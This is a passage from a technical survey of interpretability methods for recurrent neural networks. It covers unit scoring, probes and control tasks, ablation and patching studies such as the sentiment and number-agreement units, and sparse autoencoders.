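That computation is large because it grows with the product of the text length, the number of units and the number of hypotheses. The standard benchmark for DeepBase had 890,880 characters, 512 units and 190 hypotheses, which makes about 87 billion comparisons of one activation with one label. DeepBase saves work by reading the text in blocks and stopping once the scores settle. It also fits the models for many hypotheses together and stores the hypothesis values for reuse on other networks. It ran 72 times as fast as a plain Python version on average and up to 96 times as fast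 (the paper's abstract gives 72 as the maximum). The slowest setting took 10.3 minutes.

Speed encourages people to try more hypotheses, which makes the multiple-testing problem worse. Sellam and colleagues acknowledged this and added a check based on changing the input. For example, to test a unit that seems to detect conjunctions, the check takes "He watched Rick and Morty" and replaces *and* with *or*, which leaves the label unchanged, and separately with *chicken*, which changes it. If the unit does detect conjunctions, the second replacement should change its activation more.

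They tested the check on a 16-unit network that read strings of nested brackets, with digits giving the current depth. They trained four of the units to follow a chosen hypothesis, so they knew which units a search should find. The units DeepBase selected clearly passed the check when the hypothesis was "this character is a bracket", but failed when it was "the depth is 4". Replacing a 4 with another digit, which left the depth unchanged, altered the activations as much as replacing it with an opening bracket. The units had apparently learned to recognise the character 4, which appears only at depth 4, and their affinity scores on ordinary strings from that grammar could not have shown the difference.

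The same check could separate a cell that tracks quotations from one that tracks whether the number of quotation marks so far is odd. Replacing a letter with an inch sign (") leaves the text outside any quotation but flips the second cell. But someone has to think of inch signs first and write a hypothesis function that treats them correctly.

### Reading a value from the whole state

Scoring units one at a time misses anything the network stores along a direction that spans several units. A probe avoids this limit. It is a small supervised model that learns to predict a label from the whole hidden state or a chosen part of it.

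In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used probes to compare two accounts of how a network does arithmetic. They trained gated recurrent units with 15-number states to read expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time and give the answer. In the recursive account, the network works out each bracket separately and keeps the unfinished results on a stack. In the cumulative account, it keeps a single running total and remembers whether to add or subtract the next number. Both methods give −1 for this example, but they produce different intermediate numbers.

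| Just read | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 | last bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive: current result | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 | −1 |
| Cumulative: running total | 5 | 3 | 6 | −1 | −1 |

After the 3, for instance, the recursive method holds 2 − 3 = −1, while the cumulative method holds 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

Hupkes and colleagues trained a separate linear probe, which they called a diagnostic classifier, to predict each sequence from the hidden states of their best network. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predicted and true values correlated at 0.95 for the cumulative method and 0.52 for the recursive one. A third probe predicted whether the network was adding or subtracting, with 93% accuracy on expressions of that length.

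Comparing the two methods is more informative than either correlation alone. Both probes were linear and used the same states, so probe power cannot explain the gap, although one sequence may be easier to predict than the other. A single score would also not show where the fit was incomplete. The probe for the running total did badly on expressions whose brackets nest to the right, which should be easy for the cumulative method. Its predictions also drifted at every symbol, while the true total changes only at numbers. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly follows the cumulative method but integrates information more gradually.

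They had first inspected the 15 units by eye. Two units changed sharply when the network switched between adding and subtracting, but the output weights gave one of them almost no influence on the answer. Even with only 15 units, they compared this kind of search to looking for a needle in a haystack.

### Ranking units by their weights in a probe

A probe can also lead back to single units, because the weights of a linear probe show which units it relies on. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ranked the units of LSTM translation and language models in this way. Their probes predicted properties of each word, such as its part of speech, and training minimised

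−Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

where θ stands for the probe's weights. The λ₁ term, called an L1 penalty, pushes most weights to zero, so the probe uses few units. The λ₂ term keeps groups of similar units together. If two units are identical and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on them, the first penalty is the same however the probe divides it. The second is 1 if all the weight goes on one unit and only 0.5 if each gets half, so both units appear in the ranking.

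For English parts of speech in the translation model, the probe was 93.5% accurate using all units. Its accuracy was 69.8% when only the top-ranked 10% of units were kept and the rest set to zero, and 15.8% when only the bottom 10% were kept. But when Dalvi and colleagues trained a new probe on the bottom 10% alone, it reached 80.6%, against 89.1% for one trained on the top 10%. The ranking therefore reflects which units the first probe used, although low-ranked units also contain much of the information.

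A simple baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag, without any network, is 91.6% accurate. The full probe beats this baseline by only two points, and the probe retrained on the top 10% does worse. Most of the probes' accuracy could come from the identity of the word the network has just read.

Within those limits, the rankings showed that the models spread some kinds of information over many more units than others. Nouns and verbs involved dozens of units, but a couple were enough for the months of the year. Even one of the month units did not respond only to months, since the ten words that most activated it included nine months and *presidential*. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) applied the same kind of penalty to transformers and found a similar contrast, with verbs spread over many neurons and interjections concentrated in a few.

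### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

A single label can fit a unit badly even when the unit does something simple. Suppose a unit fires on every character in strings and comments and nowhere else, and the text contains equal amounts of both. Its IoU with "string" is 0.5, but its IoU with "string OR comment" is 1.

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) automated the search for such combinations. It used a beam search because there are too many possible formulas to check them all. The procedure scores every concept in a list by its IoU with a neuron and keeps the best ten. It then extends each of these with another concept, using AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a set length.

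In an image classifier, formulas of up to ten concepts raised the mean IoU by 68%, from 0.059 to 0.099. But an IoU of 0.099 corresponds to an F1 of only 0.18, so most of what these neurons do remains unexplained. Longer formulas also have more chances to match by accident, and allowing them never forces the search's best score down. Scoring the final formula on examples the search did not use would separate real gains from chance matches.

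Their language experiment used a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another. A recurrent network encodes the two sentences, but Mu and Andreas examined neurons in a later, non-recurrent layer because the recurrent features are often far removed from the final decision. The concept list contained parts of speech, the 2,000 most common words and several levels of overlap between the sentences. One neuron fired mostly when the second sentence contained *nobody*, with an IoU of 0.465. Mu and Andreas then used the formula to predict a mistake. The network correctly judged that "The ladies are cooking" follows from a sentence about three women preparing a meal. When they changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network called it a contradiction, although the correct answer was that it might or might not be true.

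This is better evidence than the IoU, because the formula led to a new input and a specific error. It still doesn't show that this neuron caused the error, since the word *nobody* could affect many other neurons. A survey, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), criticised the method for not testing whether its explanations reflect how the model works, and Mu and Andreas warned against treating the formulas as causal proof.

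Beam search can also miss the best formula, because a good combination may start from a concept outside the first ten. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search that always finds the formula with the highest overlap, and gives examples where beam search misses it.

The guarantee applies only to formulas built from the concepts in the list, which people still have to supply. Mu and Andreas point out that a feature missing from the annotated data cannot appear in an explanation. Some of their image neurons responded to vertical rails, for which the data had no label. The search returned "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and a person had to work out what these had in common.

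### The sentiment unit

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found the best-known single unit in a recurrent network, using a probe that was not designed to find it. They trained a 4,096-unit variant of the LSTM on 82 million Amazon product reviews for about a month. Its only task was to predict the next byte. They then ran the network over labelled reviews and trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to predict whether each review was positive from the cell state at its end.

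The regression reached 91.8% accuracy on short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, ahead of the previous best of 90.2% from a combination of 30 models. It also did very well with few labels, which suggested that a few units held most of the relevant information. Of the units that contributed most, one stood out. On longer film reviews from IMDB, its final values formed two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a regression on all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit held nearly everything the model retained about sentiment.

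Radford and colleagues also clamped the unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the network generated new reviews. With the positive setting it wrote lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and with the negative setting "A waste of time and money." Unlike classification, clamping shows that the unit's value affects the output. Some reviews written under the negative setting still included praise, which they thought might reflect the training data, where five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one. They presented random samples without counting how often the setting worked. Holding the unit at an extreme for a whole review also produces a stronger signal than the unit would give on most ordinary text.

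The two accuracies show that the other 4,095 units add little once the sentiment unit is available. Those units could still contain the same information, so it does not follow that one number holds almost all of it. An L1 penalty would make such overlap harder to detect, since it tends to put weight on the strongest of several similar units and drop the rest.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by training new classifiers on the same network's states with the sentiment unit left out. They used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, customer reviews and IMDB.

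| Units available to the classifier | Stanford | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, and on the Stanford data accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment unit on the Stanford data. A few other single units came close to it.

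This refutes the claim that the unit holds nearly all the information about sentiment. It doesn't affect the clamping result, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's inputs, not from the language model. Their results are consistent with a network in which one unit tracks sentiment unusually clearly and affects what the model writes, while many others carry weaker versions of the same signal. When they trained their own copy of the network, they also found a similar unit with the opposite sign, so such a unit is not unique to the original network.

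A second experiment raises doubts about the label. Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each Stanford test review, which lowered the accuracy of a classifier using all the units from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered it to 72.16%. On IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, one added word had little effect, but ten copies of "Wonderful" lowered accuracy to 50.30%. When they averaged the cell state over the whole review instead of taking its final value, the added words had almost no effect.

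The final state therefore seems to follow the sentiment of recent text more than that of the whole review. Similarly, Radford and colleagues described the unit as an estimate of local sentiment that changes as the review goes on, and suggested that their classifier relied on the last few sentences of long documents. Scoring the final state against one label per review cannot show whether it follows recent text or the whole review, because the end of most reviews has the same sentiment as the rest. Labelling every sentence, and including some reviews that change sentiment halfway, would distinguish the two.

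### What a probe can find and what the network uses

Hupkes and colleagues argued that if a probe can predict a quantity accurately, the network is computing it. One objection is that the probe may compute the quantity itself. A large enough probe could learn which label goes with each word, and the hidden state would then only need to encode which word it is.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how well a probe can memorise labels for words. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control. On states from ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden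 layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could have succeeded on the real task by memorising words. Reducing its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy on real tags.

Control tasks can also give misleading results. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, although other tests indicated the opposite. The paper traces the conflict to the assumption that a hidden state cannot contain information about random tags. But a random tag depends entirely on the word, and hidden states contain plenty of information about the word.

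A control must also match the shortcut it is meant to catch. For quotation, where the risk comes from long runs, shifted labels would be a better control than random tags for each character because they keep the runs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Success is more common for earlier positions, so one control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average margin was about 0.28 for the probes on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for those on Qwen 2.5 7B. These probes read whole states, so they do not show whether any single unit carries the information.

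Sparse probes, such as those of Gurnee and colleagues, address memorisation more directly. A probe trained on one unit has only a weight and a threshold to adjust, so it cannot store a tag for every word. Searching thousands of units for the best one again raises the multiple-testing problem, but testing the chosen unit on held-out text can address this.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that the ranking of units also depends on the probe. They compared two published methods that rank neurons using probes with a simpler one of their own, which ranks neurons by how far their average activations differ between labels. They ran all three on a multilingual version of BERT, across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. For each combination, they tested both probes with every ranking, its reverse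 and a random order.

In almost half of the cases, good rankings beat random ones and random ones beat reversed ones, as expected. In the rest, one probe did better with neurons in random or even reversed order than the other probe did with its own best neurons. High accuracy from a few top-ranked neurons may therefore reflect a good probe more than a good ranking. The rankings agreed somewhat. Three random sets of 100 neurons out of 768 would have fewer than two in common on average, and the sets chosen by the three methods always had more.

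Even a perfect probe and a perfect ranking would not show whether the network uses the information. When Sellam and colleagues trained probes on an LSTM translation model with random weights, the probes still detected full stops well, though they failed on most higher-level grammar. The random network had learned nothing, but its state changed with its input, and the probes picked up the change. High correlations between a single unit and a label appeared only in the trained model, so they were better evidence here than the probes' success.

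The units that best predict a label only partly overlap with the units that matter most to the output. Dalvi and colleagues set units in their translation model to zero, starting with those most useful for predicting parts of speech. This hurt translation less than starting with units that had close counterparts in separately trained networks, a ranking that uses no labels. The overlap may be greater in networks trained to assign labels. *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?* (2019) reports that dropping an arbitrary neuron from an LSTM made little difference, whereas dropping neurons specialised for a label clearly reduced accuracy on that label.

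Antverg and Belinkov found the clearest case of a difference between how accurately a probe can predict an attribute from neurons and how much the model uses those neurons. They changed the values of each method's top neurons inside the model and measured how much its predictions changed for the attribute in question. Their simple ranking by averages was unremarkable by probe accuracy, but it selected neurons that the model used more than those chosen by either probe.

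## Removing or fixing units to test what they do

Researchers test whether a network uses a unit by removing it (ablation), holding it at a chosen value (clamping), or copying in the value it had on a different input (patching), then measuring how the network's output changes. The hand-built quotation cell is a convenient example because the cell's output is always about 0.76 inside a quotation and −0.76 outside.

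### Ablation, clamping and patching

The simplest ablation sets the unit's output to zero. For the quotation cell, zero is halfway between "inside" and "outside", a value the cell never produces in normal use. Mean ablation uses the unit's average output instead. If a tenth of the text is in quotations, the average is 0.1 × 0.76 − 0.9 × 0.76 ≈ −0.61, close to the value for "outside", so the cell would seem to matter only inside quotations. Resample ablation replaces the output with one recorded on a randomly chosen input, so every value is one the cell produces in normal use. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) calls this the most realistic of the three.

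In a recurrent network, the effect also depends on which value the researcher changes and for how long. Zeroing the quotation cell's output for one ordinary character affects only the predictions made at that character, because the cell state still holds the correct value. Zeroing the cell state once disables the cell permanently. Its output h becomes zero, so the candidate value g = tanh(−10h) is also zero, and the next quotation mark writes another zero to the cell state.

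Clamping the cell at 0.76 tests whether the network writes as if it were inside a quotation. The sentiment unit experiment used the same method, fixing the unit while the network wrote reviews. Patching copies the cell's value from one run into another, for example from a run on *He said "we* into a run on *He said we*. If this makes a closing quotation mark more likely, the network uses the information in that value.

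If ablating a unit destroys a behaviour, that is evidence that the network needs the unit, whereas a patch that transfers a behaviour is evidence that changing this one value is enough to change the output. A unit can pass the patching test but not the ablation test. Suppose a network predicts a plural verb when the sum of two units' contributions is above zero, and each unit contributes 1 on sentence A and −0.5 on sentence B, giving totals of 2 and −1. Patching either unit from A into B raises B's total to 0.5 and flips the prediction. But zeroing either unit leaves 1 on A and −0.5 on B, so neither prediction changes. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that each single patch can flip a decision even though no single ablation does.

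### Ablating every unit in turn

Repeating an ablation for every unit turns the test into an automated search. A program removes one unit, measures accuracy, restores the unit and moves on to the next. Nobody has to look at activations, though someone still has to choose the behaviour and write the test sentences.

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) searched in this way for the units that make verbs agree with their subjects. They used an existing LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text from a vocabulary of 50,000. They compared the probabilities the network gave to *greets* and *greet* after a phrase such as *the boy near the cars*. The network was right if it gave the correct form the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

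The test sentences had seven structures and varied in whether each noun was singular or plural. This gave 18 conditions of 600 sentences each, or 10,800 sentences in total. Testing each of the 1,300 units on every sentence takes about 14 million runs. Testing every pair of units would take about 9 billion, so an exhaustive search is practical only for single units.

Two units stood out. A dash in the table means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

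| Words before the verb | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car kindly | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| the boys near Pat | 68.9% | 39.9% | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| the boys openly and deliberately | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
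| the boy openly and deliberately | 98.7% | – | 82% |

Removing unit 776 lowers accuracy only for plural subjects, and removing unit 988 lowers it only for singular ones. Removing any other single unit did not consistently bring accuracy close to chance on the difficult sentences, where a noun of the opposite number comes before the verb. On a set of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing unit 988 had no comparable effect.

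Lakretz and colleagues then examined the gates. To carry a subject's number past another noun, a cell should clear its old value and store the new one at the subject, then keep its forget gate near 1 and its input gate near 0 until the verb. Both units do this, except that their input gates stay slightly open for one word after the subject. This may help with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number. The units' output weights also have opposite effects on singular and plural verb forms.

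In short sentences such as *the boy greets*, removing any single unit did little damage, because other units also encode number. A linear classifier trained on those other units' activity at the subject could still identify the subject's number a few words later. But its answers became consistently wrong at an intervening noun of the opposite number, because these units switch to the number of the most recent noun. The researchers identified ten such short-range units. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten.

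### The syntax units and their connections

Something must control when the long-range units store whether a noun is singular or plural and when they release that information. Lakretz and colleagues looked for it with a probe that predicted how many phrases were still open at each word. They used 4,033 word positions, chosen so that this count did not just rise with position in the sentence. The probe explained 85% of the variance in the count, and a few units had unusually large weights in it. Ablating these "syntax units" together reduced agreement accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun, although the result for *the boys near the car* was only marginally significant (p = 0.052).

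The activity of one of these units, 1150, is high from the subject to the main verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between them, and then drops abruptly. The weights of its connections to the number units are also far from average. The table shows how many standard deviations each weight is from the mean of all the weights into that gate.

| From unit 1150 to | Forget gate | Input gate |
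|---|---|---|
| Unit 776 (plural) | +8.1 | −16.2 |
| Unit 988 (singular) | +11.2 | −7.2 |

While unit 1150 is active, these weights push the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, which preserves the stored number. When its activity turns negative after the verb, they push the gates the other way. The evidence for this account is unusually good because the researchers found the two kinds of unit by different methods before looking at the weights between them. But the weights show only what unit 1150 could do. Setting those four weights to zero and repeating the agreement test would show how much the network depends on them.

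The result also holds in other networks. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, repeated the search in 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. To avoid testing every pair of units, they ranked the units by their individual effects, then removed the top one, the top two and so on up to ten. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, average accuracy fell to chance after two removals, then below chance with more, because the damaged networks defaulted to the singular. In 19 of the 20 networks, the top unit had the same gate pattern as the English units. Grammatical gender also depended on very few units.

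A mechanism this small should store the grammatical number of only one distant subject at a time. It should therefore fail at *watches* in "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", because it is already storing the number of *boy*. The Italian network scored below chance on such inner verbs, while Italian speakers found them hard but stayed above chance. This is stronger support than another ablation would be, because the account predicted errors on a kind of sentence that the search had not used.

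### Ranking cells by their response to simple signals

Ablation requires a full evaluation for every unit. Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, tried to predict which cells matter without running the network on its task. They treated each LSTM cell as a one-cell network, keeping its own input and recurrent weights, and fed it two standard test signals from engineering, a sine wave and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through.

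They measured how far the cell's output moved in response to the step input and how long it took to settle near its final value. Settling time is a rough guide to memory. With a constant input, a cell whose forget gate stays at 0.9 covers 90% of the distance to its final value in about 22 time steps, while one whose gate stays at 0.98 needs about 114. For the sine wave, they measured the output's size, frequency and correlation with the input.

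To check the ranking, they ablated each cell in 128-cell networks trained on four tasks. In the networks that classified handwritten digits or predicted carbon dioxide levels, removing cells with stronger responses tended to reduce performance more. In the network for stock prices, the pattern appeared mainly at the extremes of the ranking. In the network for protein structure, the average error was about the same whichever cell they removed.

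Hasani and colleagues count the protein result as a success because the cells' responses had also predicted roughly equal contributions. Their summary statistics do not fit that claim well. The spread in responses to the step was 0.54 in the protein network, nearly the same as in the digit network (0.58) and far wider than in the carbon dioxide network (0.12). Response strength therefore seems to predict importance in some networks but not others.

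Testing a cell in isolation also removes the signals that normally control it. Unit 776 keeps a number because other units set its gates correctly, and those units are missing from a one-cell network. The method is more useful for shortlisting cells, such as slow ones that might hold long-term information, than for finding out what any cell does.

### Correcting and controlling the output

Researchers can also intervene to produce a particular result. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes to predict the verb's number from the states of the same English LSTM. When the network later chose the wrong verb, the probes were already less accurate at the subject. The researchers therefore paused the network after the subject, corrected its hidden and cell states, and ran it on the rest of the sentence.

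They used the probe's gradient to make the correction, which shows how to change each coordinate to reduce the probe's error. For a logistic probe with weights w, the change is

h ← h + 0.5 (y − p) w

where y is 1 if the correct verb is plural and 0 if it is singular, and p is the probability that the probe gives to "plural". States that the probe already reads correctly and confidently hardly move.

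With the correction, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical nonsense made by swapping in random words. There were only 41 natural sentences and 369 nonsense ones, so the net gains were 3 and 18 sentences. The correction uses the right answer, so it isn't a way to improve the model in ordinary use, but it does show that the network uses the direction the probe found. The effect lasted to the verb and grew along the way in some parts of the network.

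In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) looked for important units without first choosing a behaviour. They trained three LSTM models to translate English into each of five languages, and ranked every neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. In an English–Spanish model, zeroing the top 50 of 500 neurons lowered the BLEU score, a standard 100-point measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 or 3 points for the bottom 50.

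This ranking also picked out neurons that track whether a word is inside parentheses, quotes or brackets, although it used no information about punctuation. In 13 of the 15 translation models, the neuron that best predicted this ranked in the top 40. These neurons were far from perfect detectors, with F1 scores between 0.37 and 0.76.

Bau and colleagues controlled translations by using labels to select neurons for a grammatical property and then setting their values at the relevant words. Changing one neuron turned past-tense verbs into the present in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%. Changing five neurons altered grammatical number in 37% of cases and gender in 21%. Bau and colleagues suggest that more neurons share the information about number and gender.

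### How an intervention can mislead

Ablating one unit at a time can miss units that matter, such as the short-range number units, because other units may do the same job. Ablating groups helps only if the search includes the right groups. For example, two identical quotation cells might both rank near the bottom when ablated individually, so a procedure that removes the top-ranked units together would never remove the pair.

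The intervention may also put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use, so that accuracy falls for reasons unrelated to the unit's function. An LSTM's hidden values lie between −1 and 1, but in their translation experiments Bau and colleagues needed a value of −20 to change the tense in a French example and −50 in a Chinese one. Setting units to their mean can do more damage than setting them to zero, as Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found for an image network in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. Resampling and patching use real values, but they can still combine them in unrealistic ways, for example by making one unit indicate "inside a quotation" while the rest of the state indicates "outside".

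Patching one component at a time also cannot show whether its effect would be the same if another component changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose a direct test. Let y(A, B) be the output when two components have their normal values, and write A′ and B′ for replacement values. The test computes

[y(A′, B′) − y(A′, B)] − [y(A, B′) − y(A, B)]

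which is zero if replacing B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. In a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, a transformer, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. Nothing guarantees such stability in an LSTM, where one unit can open or close another's gates.

Even a large and reliable effect does not identify a unit's function. Removing a unit that kept the whole layer's activity in its normal range would also ruin verb agreement. The evidence for the number units is stronger because removing one harms only one grammatical number and leaves easy sentences almost unaffected. But *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues, 2021) shows that a label can still be too narrow. In a small LSTM trained on an artificial language, the activity of unit 23 carried the numbers of three nested nouns, with earlier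 nouns producing smaller differences in its value. Ablation alone could not have revealed this, because it showed only that accuracy on several verbs fell close to chance when their subjects were singular, which might suggest that the unit stores one singular noun.

### Selective units and important units

Hand searches favour selective units, which respond strongly to one thing and weakly to everything else. Morcos and colleagues tested whether such units matter more to a network. They measured selectivity as

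(highest class average − average over the other classes) / (sum of the two)

A unit whose average activation is 0.9 on pictures of cats and 0.1 on other pictures has a selectivity score of 0.8. The researchers then ablated units in three image classifiers and compared the damage with the scores. The rank correlation was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in a larger network for small photographs. In a third network, trained on the large ImageNet collection, ablating selective units did no more damage than ablating others.

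The result from Morcos and colleagues is a good reason not to assume that a cell is important because its behaviour is easy to recognise. It is weaker evidence about recurrent networks, since none of the three networks was recurrent and the study measured selectivity for whole classes of pictures. Redundancy between units may also have affected the result. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), a later study found signs that selectivity is beneficial when it ablated units cumulatively, although its single-unit ablations agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues.

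Ablation also cannot show whether a network needed to develop a selective unit at all, because it tests a network that developed with the unit in place. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes penalising selectivity during training instead, then seeing how the resulting network performs. Timing may matter too, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning early in training.

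The number units are both selective and important, which may seem to contradict the results from image networks. The results probably differ partly because Morcos and colleagues measured the loss over all test images, while the agreement study looked at sentences that depend on long-distance number. Such sentences are rare in ordinary text, so removing unit 776 might barely change the LSTM's average loss, even though the unit is important for agreement in those sentences.

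### Tests in newer recurrent models

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested ablation in small LSTMs, GRUs, Mamba models and transformers. One task was to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, the same function the hand-built quotation cell computes. Jiang trained a probe to read the answer from a layer's output, removed the probe's direction from that output, and trained a second probe on what was left. In Mamba, the first probe was 98.7% accurate and the second 98.8%, so the output still contained the answer after the ablation removed one way of reading it.

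A small drop in accuracy after removing one direction does not show that a model doesn't use the information, though people often infer this. On the odd-or-even task and another that tracks a sequence of rearrangements, no model lost more than 4.9% of its accuracy when one direction was removed. Jiang then repeatedly trained a probe and removed its direction, until no probe beat chance or 100 of the layer's 128 directions were gone. On the odd-or-even task, the LSTM and the newer Mamba-2 each lost 97% of their accuracy above chance, and the GRU lost 78%. Removing the same number of random directions from the LSTM did not lower its accuracy.

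Removing so many directions shows that the models depend on the information, but it doesn't locate a compact mechanism. Even after 100 removals, a new probe on the LSTM was 86% accurate. In one of the four Mamba models trained on the task, by contrast, 23 removals brought the probe to chance and the model still solved the task, so it did not depend on any version of the answer that a linear probe could read at that layer. Jiang also changed only the output that each layer passes on, leaving the memory inside the layer intact.

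Patching and single-direction ablation gave different results. In a pretrained Mamba with 24 layers, Jiang patched the output near the top of the network at one position and recovered 97.5% of the difference in output between a normal and a corrupted input. Yet removing a single probe direction from this model did not clearly harm its performance on the odd-or-even task at any layer. There was a similar contrast in the hybrid models that answered correctly with a recurrent block silenced but changed their answers when it was patched.

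*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) patched and zeroed groups of dimensions in Mamba, a state-space model. The strongest groups, found with sparse autoencoders, scored 0.72 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency, while groups found with probes scored 0.55 and 0.42. The paper concludes that no group was sufficient alone and that Mamba's behaviour depends on several working together.

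## Learning features from the state without labels

Scoring, probing and most ablation studies can find only behaviours that someone has already labelled or written test sentences for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labels or test sentences, because it learns a dictionary of directions from activations alone and people name the directions afterwards. *Position* (2025) argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts and notes that early versions worked on images and learned features such as edges.

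### Three features in two units

In another version of the earlier example, two units store three features along directions 120 degrees apart, with quotation at (0.71, 0.71), web address at (−0.97, 0.26) and table at (0.26, −0.97). Each feature varies in strength. A weak quotation, at strength 0.3, gives the first unit a value of 0.21, while a table at full strength gives it 0.26, so any threshold on this unit low enough to catch the weak quotation will also catch the table. The second unit has the same problem with quotations and web addresses. A search over units would therefore find none that separates quotations from the other two features, even though the direction (0.71, 0.71) does.

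An SAE has an encoder, which turns the state h into a list of activations z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the state from them:

z = ReLU(Eh + a),  ĥ = Dz + b

Here E and D are learned matrices, a and b are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z is usually much longer than h. Each of its numbers belongs to one dictionary entry, whose direction is a column of D. Training minimises

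|h − ĥ|² + α Σz

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the activations, rather than on a probe's weights, and α sets its strength.

If the rows of E and the columns of D are the three directions above, and a and b are zero, the SAE gives these results.

| Features present | State h | Eh | z | Rebuilt state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | (0.71, 0.71) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | (0.71, 0.71) |
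| Quotation at 0.3 | (0.21, 0.21) | 0.3, −0.15, −0.15 | 0.3, 0, 0 | (0.21, 0.21) |
| Table | (0.26, −0.97) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | (0.26, −0.97) |
| Quotation and web address | (−0.26, 0.97) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (−0.13, 0.48) |

The SAE identifies each feature exactly when it occurs alone, and pairs come through at half strength, as they did with direct readings.

Low reconstruction error alone would not lead training to these directions. A dictionary of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) rebuilds every state perfectly, including the pair, but it just recovers the original units. The penalty favours the three features because a full-strength quotation needs a total activation of 1.41 with the four-entry dictionary and only 1 with the three-entry one. If α = 0.1 and the features are equally common and at full strength, the three-entry dictionary has the lower average loss when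 pairs make up fewer than about one in nine of the states that contain any feature.

Many recent SAEs replace the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

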